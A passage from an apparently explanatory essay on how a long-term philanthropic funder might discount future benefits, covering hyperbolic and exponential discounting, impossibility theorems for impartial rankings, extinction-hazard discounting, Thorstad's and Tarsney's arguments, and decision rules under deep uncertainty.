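| Year 0 | Either way | 50 | 52 | Late |
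| Year 10 | From the current year | 100 | 87 | Early |
| Year 10 | By calendar date, with year 10 rescaled to 1 | 100 | 104 | Late |

The discount curve has the same shape in both cases, but it causes a reversal only when it moves along with the present. *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* (Rasmusen 2008) illustrates this with several examples. In one, Rasmusen imagines planning for his eight-year-old daughter with a rate of 10 per cent until 2015 and 5 per cent after that, because he expects her to become less impatient. He will be as happy with that plan in 2014 as in 2008. Rasmusen calls any discounting by calendar date exponential, even if the rate varies. A consistent funder always discounts exponentially in that sense, but this doesn't mean the funder uses a constant rate, as the claim about funders requires.

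A drawback of calendar weights is that two foundations with the same discount curve would disagree about the same projects merely because one is older. In the example, the funder discounts the first year at 10 per cent but the year after the first century at only about 0.9 per cent. A new foundation that adopted the curve in year 100 would discount that same year at 10 per cent. The disagreement looks arbitrary if the weights express pure time preference, but not if they reflect something that depends on the date, such as a danger that people expect to pass by the end of the century.

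*Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* argues that a group whose members discount at different rates can't have stationary preferences unless one member dictates, but can still be time consistent if it gives up time invariance. Suppose a board has two trustees with equal votes, one who discounts at 1 per cent a year and one who discounts at 5 per cent. The average of their discount weights falls at 3 per cent a year at first and at close to 1 per cent a year in the distant future. To keep to its original plan, the board must give the patient trustee about 88 per cent of the influence over decisions made in year 50. If it goes back to equal votes that year, it will want to change the plan.

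### Money pumps

Economists often defend consistency with a money pump, a series of trades that someone accepts one by one and that together leave them worse off. Suppose the funder with moving weights has a contract for the early project. In year 0 it prefers the late project and pays a small fee to swap its contract for one for that project. In year 5 it prefers the early project and pays another fee to swap back, so it has its original contract again but has lost two fees.

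A foundation can incur such losses without a trader. It could spend three years preparing the late project, abandon it in the fourth, and then pay to start the early one. This is a serious objection to hyperbolic weights that move as time passes, but the funder with calendar weights loses nothing this way. The money pump depends on reversals, which a varying discount rate doesn't have to cause.

Even against reversals, the argument is weaker than it looks. A funder who foresees the switch can refuse the first exchange or sign a binding contract in year 0. Callender adds that the exploiter would have to know when the victim's preferences will change and at what price, and that few people ever meet such an exploiter. He also thinks a preference isn't irrational merely because it could lead to a loss. The preprint *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* discusses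 this at greater length, with the example of someone who discounts at 5 per cent in every period except one, when they discount at 4.99 per cent. That person could in principle be exploited, but it would be odd to call them irrational for that reason.

Immunity from money pumps also does not make a policy sensible, because an exponential discounter can have any rate, however high. Callender describes someone who spends a fortune in one wild weekend and regrets it on Monday. A funder who discounted at 50 per cent a year would be consistent but would spend almost nothing on preventing a disaster 30 years away.

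### Callender's argument for a constant rate

Callender has also tried to build the best case for exponential discounting, although he doesn't find it compelling. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, starts from the idea that a benefit's position in time has no importance in itself. He distinguishes two versions of that idea, and the argument runs as follows:

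1. It should make no difference whether a benefit is past, present or future. Preferences should therefore stay the same as the present moves forward, which is time consistency.
2. It should make no difference where a benefit falls on the calendar. This is time invariance.
3. Consistency and invariance together imply stationarity.
4. Stationarity, combined with the usual axioms for a well-behaved utility function, implies exponential discounting.

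The last step comes from a 1982 theorem by the economists Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein. This route helps because stationarity has little appeal of its own. Callender gives the example of someone who prefers a three-day menu of fish, vegetables and fish to one of vegetables, fish and vegetables. If a day of fish is added to the start of both menus, that person may reverse the ranking because they don't want fish twice in a row, even if they would enjoy each meal just as much. The philosopher Schwarz agrees that consistency is attractive and stationarity is not, and gives an example about wine in which someone violates stationarity without ever disagreeing with their future self.

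One objection to the first premise is that people have good reasons to change their minds, since they learn things and their tastes and circumstances change. Callender cites a field experiment in rural Nigeria in which about 43 per cent of participants departed from their earlier choices, but only about half of these had non-stationary preferences. Those who changed their minds despite stationary preferences had often suffered an unexpected fall in income, and it isn't irrational to want money sooner after such a loss. The time consistency that matters to a funder applies only when nothing but the date has changed, so these cases don't count against it. But they do mean that a foundation can rationally revise a 50-year plan.

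Dates matter, so the second premise seems absurd at first. Strotz gave the example of champagne, which is worth more on a birthday than the day after. The philosopher Katie Steele replied that one should count birthday champagne as a better good and leave the discount function alone. A funder can likewise count a flood barrier finished before the flood as a better good than one finished too late to be useful.

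Steele's reply works well for pure time preference. Once the benefits reflect everything that depends on the date, it is hard to see why 2090 should have a special weight. So a funder who insists on pure time preference has a fairly good reason to use a constant rate. But if the discount function also covers the chance that anyone will be alive to benefit, the second premise has no force, because that risk can differ from one century to the next. Callender objects that people can rarely separate pure time preference from the other effects of passing time, such as ageing and the expectation of death. He limits this objection to individuals. A foundation does not age, but it may expect its best opportunities to come and go.

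The argument also fails to show that later benefits should count for less because, as Callender points out, a constant rate can be zero. His two premises allow the length of a delay to matter, but he also formulates a stricter neutrality that rules this out and so requires a zero rate. Someone who accepts the premises because time seems irrelevant in itself will probably accept the stricter version too. They would then give every year the same weight, which is exponential discounting only in a trivial sense.

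### Equal treatment over an endless future

Giving every generation equal weight causes problems if the future has no end. Economists usually describe impartiality with two conditions. Equal treatment means that swapping the well-being of any two generations leaves a stream of well-being across generations equally good. The Pareto condition means that a stream becomes better if some generation gains and none loses.

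The economist Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete ranking of endless streams can satisfy both conditions and be continuous in Koopmans's sense. A defender of impartiality could reject continuity for the reason given above, but *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* (Basu and Mitra, 2003) shows that even without continuity, no formula that gives every stream a number can satisfy both conditions.

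Equal treatment and the Pareto condition together require more separate scores than the real numbers can hold. We can label the generations with the fractions between 0 and 1, because there are as many such fractions as whole numbers. Each real number r between 0 and 1 then defines a stream in which generations labelled below r have one unit of well-being and the rest have none. If one more generation gets a unit, the Pareto condition requires the score to rise, which leaves a gap between the old score and the new one. If the cut-off r rises slightly instead, infinitely many generations gain, so by equal treatment and the Pareto condition the resulting stream must score higher than the one with the single extra unit. The gaps for different cut-offs therefore can't overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, but there are more cut-offs than fractions, so there can't be a separate gap for every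 cut-off.

In 1980, the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a complete impartial ranking without scores exists. His proof uses the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that allows infinitely many selections at once without any rule for making them. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that the weaker axioms behind almost all of formal economics are not enough to prove that such a ranking exists, and that nobody can describe one explicitly. Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, showed by a different route that an impartial ranking that satisfies the Pareto condition is either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly. A funder therefore could never write such a complete ranking into a grant policy or a spreadsheet.

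Zame also mistakenly claimed that any impartial ranking must leave almost all pairs of streams tied or incomparable. Greinecker and Nielsen's correction to the paper, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, shows that a complete impartial ranking can have almost no ties. Like Svensson's example, theirs needs the axiom of choice, so it is no more usable. Zame's other results stand.

### The overtaking criterion

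An impartial funder can still compare many endless streams by their running totals. One stream overtakes another if, from some year onwards, its total stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. In symbols, B is better than A if

lim inf Σ (Bᵢ − Aᵢ) > 0

where the sum runs from year 1 to year n, and lim inf is the lowest level to which the lead keeps returning, or which it approaches, as n grows.

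Suppose stream A brings 5 units of benefit in the first year and 1 in every later year, and stream B brings 1 unit in the first year and 2 in every later year. Both totals are infinite, but B's running total equals A's in year 5 and exceeds it in every later year. The criterion therefore ranks B higher without discounting.

| Running total after year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
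| A | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The criterion can't rank C and D. C brings 1 unit in the first year and 2 in every later odd-numbered year, while D brings 2 in every even-numbered year. The stream with the higher running total changes every year, so neither stays ahead permanently. If the benefits in every year are random and independent, almost every pair of streams is impossible to rank for the same reason.

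Real funding decisions are rarely like that. If a project costs 10 units now and prevents the loss of 1 unit in every later year, its total benefit exceeds its cost from year 11 onward, so the criterion ranks funding it above not funding it. The criterion is less helpful with the endlessly postponed splurge, because it ranks each later date above the one before and so identifies no best date. Its gaps also can't be filled by turning it into a score, because Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007) proved in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that no numerical function preserves its rankings.

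A funder who wants to assign a number to every endless future must therefore give up equal treatment, but it still needn't discount at a constant rate. The 1/t² weights satisfy the Pareto condition and all of Koopmans's axioms except stationarity, and they cause no reversals if the funder ties them to calendar dates. The impossibility theorems show that impartiality conflicts with a complete numerical ranking, but they don't establish a duty to discount exponentially. A funder who accepts a few unranked pairs may keep equal weights.

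## Models in which the chance of catastrophe does the discounting

A funder who gives everyone's well-being equal weight may still discount later benefits, because there may be nobody left to enjoy them. Few people dispute this reason for discounting, and it comes closer than any other to producing exponential weights. Whether it does produce them depends on what the funder knows about the danger of catastrophe and whether the funder's money can change it.

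### A known and constant hazard

The hazard rate h is the chance per year that a catastrophe ends the stream of future benefits, given that it has not yet happened. If h never changes, the chance of getting through one year is exp(−h), the chance of getting through two is exp(−h) × exp(−h), and the chance of getting through t years is

S(t) = exp(−ht)

A benefit u in year t therefore has an expected value of exp(−ht) × u. A funder who cares equally about every year will choose as if it were certain of the future and had a pure time preference of h. Economists have known about this equivalence since at least 1965, when Menahem Yaari published a paper on it. Stern's 0.1 per cent a year is a hazard of this kind, and implies a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction within a century and an expected future of 1,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng also accepts discounting for the chance of extinction,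 but prefers to call the rate an uncertainty discount rate.

Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, extends this discounting from extinction to any event that would make the funder's choice irrelevant. He permits discounting for such an event only if the choice doesn't affect its probability and what happens afterwards is equally good or bad whatever the funder chose. In a model of climate policy, a plague unrelated to the climate fails the second condition because the policy may affect how many people are alive to catch it.

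If there is a 90 per cent chance that no such event happens in a hundred years, the yearly rate is 0.9^(−1/100) − 1, or about 0.105 per cent. Mintz-Woo's proof uses the same formula but puts in the probability that the event does happen. That can't be right, because lowering the danger from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would then raise the rate from 2.3 per cent to 4.7 per cent.

The philosopher John Broome would rather list the possible futures, give each a probability and a value, and add up the results. This is more transparent, and Mintz-Woo agrees that it would be ideal, but he defends the discount rate because it spares the funder from having to say how bad extinction is. If extinction is equally likely and equally bad under both policies, it cancels out of the comparison. The funder loses this advantage when a project affects the chance of extinction.

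Broome also objects that discounting makes value depend on when one is judging. Someone living before Caesar would give less weight to the deaths in the World Wars than to those in Caesar's much smaller wars, which seems absurd to us. This is a good objection to pure time preference, but it doesn't apply to discounting for a hazard. Anyone who knew the World Wars would happen would also know that people would still be around in 1914, and so would have no reason to discount those deaths.

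The philosopher Simon Caney rejects discounting even for risk. Writing about climate change, he holds that it makes no difference whether the probability of a harm is 100 or 85 per cent. But a funder who can prevent only one of two equal harms should surely choose the certain one.

If the hazard is known, constant and beyond the funder's control, the funder should discount exponentially. This result depends on all three conditions. If the hazard falls over time, for example, the discount rate falls with it, and the discounting is no longer exponential.

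### When nobody knows the hazard

No one knows the yearly chance of extinction. A funder might think it is either 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, with equal probability. Because the funder needs the chance that people survive, it should average the chances of survival under the two hazards rather than discount at the average hazard of 0.505 per cent.

| Year | Survival if the hazard is 1% | Survival if it is 0.01% | Expected survival | Survival at the average hazard | Certainty-equivalent rate |
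| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% | 95% | 95% | 0.49% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 68% | 60% | 0.39% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% | 48% | 8% | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 90% | 45% | 0.6% | 0.08% |

The certainty-equivalent rate is the single constant rate that would give the same expected survival. It falls because a dangerous world probably won't last long enough to affect the later averages. If people are still alive in year 100, the chance that they live in the dangerous world has dropped from 50 per cent to 27 per cent. If they are still alive in year 500, it is about 0.7 per cent.

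The difference is large enough to affect decisions. At the average hazard, a harm in year 500 must be about 12 times as large as one in year 10 to justify the same spending, but with the correct average it must be only about twice as large.

The economist Martin Weitzman proved a general version of this in 1998. As Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future*, state it, someone who is unsure which of several discount rates is right should discount the very distant future at close to the lowest. To see why, let h₁ be the lowest rate and p₁ its probability, and take the lowest rate outside the brackets:

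S(t) = exp(−h₁t) × [p₁ + p₂ exp(−(h₂ − h₁)t) + p₃ exp(−(h₃ − h₁)t) + …]

Every term in the brackets except p₁ shrinks towards zero. Eventually S(t) is almost exactly p₁ × exp(−h₁t), which falls at the rate h₁. Anchugina and colleagues use rates of 1, 2 and 3 per cent, each with probability one third. The weights fall at 2 per cent a year at first, about 1.4 per cent in year 100 and 1.01 per cent in year 500.

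The lowest rate determines how fast the distant weights fall, but their level also depends on p₁. If the funder in the table gave the 0.01 per cent hazard a probability of only 1 per cent, expected survival to year 500 would be about 1.6 per cent instead of 48 per cent. A 1 per cent chance that the hazard is zero, however, would keep every weight above 0.01 forever. The value of the distant future can therefore depend mostly on the probability the funder gives to very safe worlds, which is hard to estimate.

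### A whole range of hazards

The hazard could also lie anywhere in a continuous range. A simple choice is an exponential prior, which makes low hazards more likely than high ones and gives a hazard of h the probability density (1/m) exp(−h/m), where m is the mean. Averaging survival over all the possible hazards gives

S(t) = ∫ (1/m) exp(−h/m) exp(−ht) dh = (1/m) ÷ (1/m + t) = 1/(1 + mt)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. This is a hyperbolic discount function, although each possible hazard on its own would give exponential weights. Peter Sozou explained hyperbolic discounting in this way in 1998. Brody and Hughston (2018), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, derive the same curve from a population of exponential discounters with different rates. They call it the least biased model for someone who knows only the mean rate.

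If m is 0.2 per cent, the weight of year 500 is 0.5, compared with 0.37 for a known hazard of 0.2 per cent. By year 5,000 the weights are 0.09 and 0.00005.

The sum of the weights 1/(1 + mt) grows without limit. With m at 0.2 per cent, it reaches about 347 over the first 500 years and about 3,800 over the first million. Humanity's expected future is therefore infinitely long, even though humanity is certain to die out eventually. This is because a world with hazard h lasts 1/h years on average, and the exponential prior gives enough probability to hazards near zero to make the average of 1/h infinite.

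This result depends on the prior. Brody and Hughston also consider a wider family of priors, which gives weights of the form (1 + mt/λ)^(−λ), where λ controls how much probability lies near zero. If λ is 1, the weights follow the hyperbolic curve. If λ is 2, the prior gives very low hazards much less probability, and the expected future at a mean hazard of 0.2 per cent is 1,000 years. Two funders who assume the same mean hazard can therefore disagree about whether the value of the future is finite.

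The funder may not know m either. Anchugina and colleagues show that the average of several hyperbolic curves is close, in the far future, to a hyperbola whose rate is the harmonic mean of their rates (the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals). For rates of 1, 2 and 3 per cent, this is about 1.64 per cent. Unlike in Weitzman's result, every possible rate continues to matter, because no hyperbola falls fast enough to become negligible relative to the others.

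Hyperbolic weights led to reversals when a funder restarted them at each new date. Here they don't, because the funder learns from survival. After s years without a catastrophe, an exponential prior stays exponential, but its mean falls from m to m/(1 + ms). A funder that started with a mean of 0.2 per cent a year would have a mean of 0.1 per cent after 500 years. With the new mean, it trades off any two later years exactly as it planned to at the start. It would change its plan only if it ignored the evidence and went back to 0.2 per cent, or if it learnt something new about the danger.

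### Uncertain interest rates are a different problem

Weitzman dealt with interest rates, where averaging is more controversial. For example, a project might cost £1 now and pay £100 in 200 years. The interest rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent for the whole period.

One method is to calculate the project's expected present value. The £100 is worth £13.53 today at 1 per cent and about half a penny at 5 per cent, so its expected value is about £6.77. This is more than £1, so the funder should pay for the project. The certainty-equivalent rate is about 1.35 per cent.

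The other method compares what the funder would have at the end. If it put the £1 in the bank, it would have £7.39 at 1 per cent or about £22,026 at 5 per cent, an average of roughly £11,017. This is far more than £100, so by this method the funder should bank the £1. The certainty-equivalent rate is about 4.65 per cent and rises over longer periods towards the highest possible rate. The economist Christian Gollier pointed this out in 2004, and the contradiction between the two methods is called the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle.

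Gollier and Weitzman resolved it together in 2010. People who have earned 5 per cent for two centuries will be much richer than people who have earned 1 per cent, so an extra pound will do less for them. The second method ignores this and counts a pound in 200 years as equally useful in both cases. If people save sensibly, a pound today must do as much good as the money it would grow into. On the simplifying assumption that a pound today is equally useful at either rate, a pound in 200 years is worth exp(−2), or about 0.135, of a pound today at 1 per cent, and exp(−10), or about 0.000045, at 5 per cent.

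If we weight the two bank balances by how useful a pound is in each world, the £1 in the bank is worth about as much as a guaranteed £14.77 in 200 years. The project pays £100, so both methods now favour it by the same factor of 6.77. If a pound today is not equally useful in both worlds, the probabilities need a further adjustment, but the long-run rate still falls towards the lowest possible one. Economists widely accept something like Weitzman's conclusion but still disagree about exactly when it holds.

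None of this is necessary for hazards, because the average of exp(−ht) is the probability that people survive to year t, whatever anyone thinks about wealth or saving. There is no rival method, since the average of exp(ht) isn't the probability of anything. Brody and Hughston compare the risk of calamity to the risk that a borrower defaults, and they would include the risk of calamity in a project's expected payoff, not in the discount rate. This is sensible, because market interest rates can move for many reasons unrelated to survival.

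### Paying to lower the hazard

So far the funder has had no influence over the hazard. If it can pay for projects that reduce the hazard, Mintz-Woo's first condition no longer holds.

If the hazard is 0.2 per cent a year, the expected future is 1/0.002 = 500 years. A project that cuts the hazard by a tenth for one year raises the chance of surviving that year by 0.02 percentage points, which adds 0.1 year to the expected future (0.0002 × 500). A project that cuts it by a tenth permanently makes the expected future 1/0.0018, or about 556 years, a gain of about 56 years. The permanent cut is worth more than 500 times as much as the temporary one, even though both reduce the hazard by the same amount in the first year.

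The benefits also arrive at different times. After the temporary cut, the extra chance of survival is about 0.02 percentage points in the first year and shrinks exponentially after that. After the lasting cut, it is 0.2 percentage points in year 10 and 3.9 in year 500, peaks in about year 527, and then declines. In both cases, a funder who applied a 0.2 per cent discount rate to the benefits would count the risk of extinction twice, because these figures already include it.

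### Thorstad's argument

People who think extinction is likely usually think it especially important to prevent. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that a high risk tends to make prevention less valuable. He starts from a model that he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

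v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent a century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, and does nothing about later risks, is worth fv, where v is the value of one century. This is true at any level of risk. If the risk is higher, the same fractional cut adds more to the chance of survival, but the future it saves is proportionally shorter. Halving a 20 per cent risk is therefore worth as much as halving a 2 per cent risk, and no such project can be worth more than v.

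A century with ten billion people alive at any time contains a trillion years of life, so a project that removed a tenth of the risk would save the equivalent of 100 billion years of life. But individual grants achieve far less. Thorstad gives the example of a project that reduces the risk by one trillionth. On these figures, that is worth about one year of life, so helping a few people out of poverty might well do more good.

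He then relaxes the assumptions, and high risk continues to count against prevention:

| Assumption | Value of the project | With a risk of 20% and a cut of a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut lasts one century | fv | 0.1v |
| Same, but later centuries grow in value as 1, 2, 3 … | fv/r | 0.5v |
| Same, but they grow as 1, 4, 9 … | fv(2 − r)/r² | 4.5v |
| Cut lasts for ever, with no growth | (f/(1 − f)) × v/r | 0.56v |

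At a risk of 0.2 per cent, the second and third values rise to 50v and 49,950v. Even permanently cutting a 20 per cent risk by 90 per cent is worth only 45 centuries, because a 2 per cent risk would remain.

Thorstad suggests that people who want to give less weight to the far future could appeal to the risk of catastrophe instead of pure time preference. But plausible levels of risk support only a low discount rate. A risk of 20 per cent a century is about 0.22 per cent a year, and at that rate a benefit 500 years from now keeps about a third of its weight. Discount rates of several per cent a year would be justified only if the world were far more dangerous than even most pessimists expect.

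### If the danger passes

The main reply is that the risk may be high now and much lower later. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was going through a time of perils because technology had made it powerful before it had become wise. If humanity survives this period, it could have a very long future, which would make reducing today's risk extremely valuable.

Thorstad agrees that this would restore the case for prevention, but only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. He compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first has good reason to spend a great deal on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and may as well enjoy the time they have.

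The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20 per cent a century until the danger passes.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad examines three reasons to think the risk will fall. One is that people may become wiser, for example by cooperating more, but he finds this too vague to justify a drop of several orders of magnitude. If each of the largest nations already has at least a twentieth of the world's population, uniting everyone would make extinction matter at most twenty times as much to their governments as it does now.

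Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption does less for them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his economic model, risk rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while pessimists mostly worry about new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since anyone able to deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country has an incentive to leave that spending to others.

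The third reason is that settling other planets would protect humanity from local disasters. But this mainly helps with natural risks, which Ord puts at one in ten thousand for the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Thorstad leaves open whether artificial intelligence could end the time of perils, since that question would need its own paper.

These objections are good reasons to doubt that the risk will fall, but they do not establish that prevention has little long-term value. Someone who gives only a 10 per cent chance to the most favourable case in the table, and otherwise expects a 20 per cent risk in every century, should value the project at about 16v, which is 160 times its value if the risk never falls. As in Weitzman's result, the safe worlds account for almost all of the average. To support his conclusion, Thorstad would have to show that a safe future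 is extremely unlikely, and he shows only that nobody has made a convincing case for it.

### Effects that fade

Preventing extinction this century doesn't guarantee that the benefit will last. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2019) models this using "exogenous nullifying events", after which it no longer matters whether the project succeeded. These include bad events, such as a later catastrophe that would have killed everyone anyway, and good ones, such as the evolution of another intelligent species that takes humanity's place. If these events occur at a constant rate r, the chance that the project still makes a difference after t years is exp(−rt).

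His main model assumes that humanity will eventually settle other stars. In a simplified form, the value of the project is

p × ∫ (value on Earth + value elsewhere at time t) × exp(−rt) dt

Here p is the amount by which the project raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists in a thousand years, when Tarsney's far future begins. The value elsewhere grows roughly with the cube of time, because settlers spread in every direction. The total is still finite, as in PhilGoetz's example of a growing civilisation, but exponential decline may take a very long time to outweigh this growth.

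Tarsney makes a cautious estimate of p, the amount by which a $1 million grant raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. The grant pays for about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in that time. He assumes that devoting all of that work to survival could raise the chance by one percentage point, so the grant's share is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

In the 2023 version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, he compares this with spending $1 million on vitamin A supplements, which he estimates would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. Preventing extinction is the better choice if r is below about 0.0135 per cent a year, or one nullifying event about every 7,400 years. Most published estimates of near-term existential risk imply at least 0.01 per cent a year, and the astronomer Martin Rees's 50 per cent chance that humanity will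 not survive the century implies about 0.69 per cent. So if r stays near today's estimated risks, the supplements will often be the better choice.

The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that people will settle the stars. If ten billion healthy people instead stayed on Earth forever, the same grant would beat the supplements only if nullifying events happened less often than about once every 50 million years.

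Tarsney holds r constant partly for simplicity and partly to make his own case harder to prove, but he also considers what happens if r is unknown. Once r is low enough for the settlement of other stars to matter, a tenfold fall in r makes the project about 10,000 times as valuable. Even a one in a thousand chance that r is a tenth of the break-even rate is then enough to give preventing extinction the higher expected value. Tarsney concludes that the case for the far future is robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that it may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. A discount rate can't settle whether a funder should act on such probabilities, because that depends on which decision rule the funder should use.

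### Does danger make people impatient?

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how extinction risk affects people's willingness to wait. In their model, each person has a constant yearly chance m of dying, humanity has a constant yearly chance M of extinction, and nobody has a pure time preference. Selfish people discount for both dangers. If the population is constant, people who care about their descendants as much as themselves discount only for extinction, because a new person replaces each one who dies.

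The paper also considers a gene's chances of being passed on. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so births make up for only part of the loss when someone dies. Growiec and Prettner don't estimate M or m. The table is based on a mortality rate of 1 per cent and the assumption that half of a parent's genes are passed on.

| Point of view | Discount factor | Discount rate if M is 0.2% | If M is 1% |
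| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish individual | (1 − M)(1 − m) | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Family of constant size | 1 − M | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Genetic lineage | (1 − M)(1 − m)^0.5 | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Extinction risk raises the discount rate by the same amount in every row, but the proportional increase is largest for people who care about their descendants, because a family with children can survive the death of one member but not the death of everyone. If M rises from 0.2 to 1 per cent, a sea wall that will be useful in 100 years loses more than half its value to such a family.

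Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who take extinction seriously will be less willing to invest in preventing it. They think this may help explain why governments spend so little on climate change, pandemics and dangerous AI. Their result is theoretical, and they don't test whether people who learn of a greater danger actually become less patient. The effect depends on what people believe about M, so it can't explain neglect by people who think the risk is close to zero. Growiec and Prettner suggest that such people neglect it because it has never happened.

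They make one exception, allowing people to support a project they believe will lower the risk. But efforts to prevent extinction are meant to lower the risk, so the exception covers most of the cases that matter. Removing a danger is also worth more when the danger is larger. Suppose there is a background hazard of 0.2 per cent a year that nobody can change, and a new technology adds 0.2 per cent. Permanently removing the new danger doubles the expected future from 250 years to 500. If the technology adds 0.8 per cent instead, removing it raises the expected future from 100 years to 500.

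The paradox returns if a project can remove only a small part of the danger. Permanently cutting a total annual hazard of 0.2 per cent by a tenth adds about 56 years to expected survival, while the same proportional cut to a hazard of 1 per cent adds only about 11. Thorstad's argument is limited in the same way, because high risk makes prevention less valuable only when most of the risk will remain afterwards. If the project can eliminate the risk, prevention is more valuable when the risk is high.

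The model can also give later years more weight than earlier ones. If a family grows by 1 per cent a year, cares about the total well-being of its members and faces an extinction risk of 0.2 per cent a year, its discount factor is 0.998 × 1.01, or about 1.008. The factor is above 1 because population growth outweighs the risk of extinction.

### Comparisons in which discounting cancels

A funder who can't settle on a hazard or discount rate can still make some decisions. The discount function can cancel out of a choice between two projects, as it did in the gamble in Ord's essay *Robust longterm comparisons*.

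Let W be the discounted value of the whole future after this year. Suppose a one-off danger has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone this year. One project would reduce that chance to 4 per cent, which is worth 0.01 × W. Another would make every later year 1 per cent better if people survive, which is worth 0.95 × 0.01 × W. The first project is worth about 5 per cent more, whatever the value of W, because W multiplies both.

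As with the gamble, both projects must scale the whole future up or down from the same date. W must also be finite, which it isn't under the hyperbolic weights above if every year is equally good. Neither project may change the shape of the discount function. A third project, which would permanently cut the later hazard by a tenth, breaks this condition because it adds more to distant years than to near ones.

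With a later hazard of 0.2 per cent a year, the three projects have these values, in discounted years of life for humanity:

| Pure time preference | Reducing this year's danger | Making every later year 1% better | Cutting the later hazard by a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5.0 | 4.75 | 53 |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The first project beats the second in every row. The third is by far the best without pure time preference, falls behind the first at about 1.7 per cent, and is the worst at 5 per cent. A funder can choose between the first two without taking a position on discounting, but needs one to compare them with the third.

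## Decision rules for when probabilities are missing

A funder can average over possible hazards only if it has a probability for each one. Under deep uncertainty, it may have only a range. Suppose experts agree that the yearly hazard is constant and lies between 0.01 and 1 per cent, but the funder has no reason to think any part of that range is more likely than another. The funder can provide either 0.3 units of benefit now or 1 unit in year 500. As before, the later unit has a weight of about 0.95 at the lowest hazard and 0.007 at the highest.

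Whether the present benefit is worth more than the later one depends on the hazard, so the funder needs a rule for choosing without probabilities, or with very tentative ones. In the table, V(a, h) is the value of option a if the hazard is h, and V*(h) is the value of the best option at that hazard.

| Rule | What the funder does | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | Picks the option with the best worst case | Maximise minₕ V(a, h) |
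| Minimax regret | Picks the option that could fall least far short of the best choice | Minimise maxₕ [V*(h) − V(a, h)] |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion | Averages over tentative probabilities μ(h), with extra emphasis on bad results | Maximise Σ μ(h) φ(V(a, h)), where φ is a curve that flattens as V rises |
| Robust satisficing | Picks the option that reaches a target v over the widest range of hazards | Maximise the width of the range where V(a, h) ≥ v |

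### The same choice under different rules

The difference in the square brackets is the funder's regret. If the hazard turns out to be 0.01 per cent, a funder who took the present benefit gets 0.3 when it could have had 0.95.

| | 0.3 units now | 1 unit in year 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value if the hazard is 0.01% | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Value if the hazard is 1% | 0.30 | 0.007 |
| Worst value | 0.30 | 0.007 |
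| Greatest regret | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Two funders with the same information and equal concern for people in year 500 can still choose differently. A maximin funder takes the present benefit because its worst outcome is 0.30, compared with 0.007 for the later one. A minimax-regret funder takes the later benefit because its largest possible regret is 0.29, compared with 0.65 for the present one.

The minimax-regret funder still discounts. It would switch to the present benefit if that were worth more than 0.48, halfway between the highest and lowest weights. For a benefit in year 100, the halfway point is 0.68. These weights correspond to discount rates of about 0.15 and 0.39 per cent, the same as for the earlier funder who gave hazards of 0.01 and 1 per cent equal probability. The rate is lower for more distant benefits, so the discounting isn't exponential.

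Minimax regret is awkward because an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the funder could also build a shelter worth 0.8 units if the hazard is 1 per cent and nothing if it is 0.01 per cent. The greatest regret is now 0.79 for the later benefit, 0.95 for the shelter and still 0.65 for the present benefit. The funder therefore chooses the present benefit, although it would choose the later one if the shelter were not an option.

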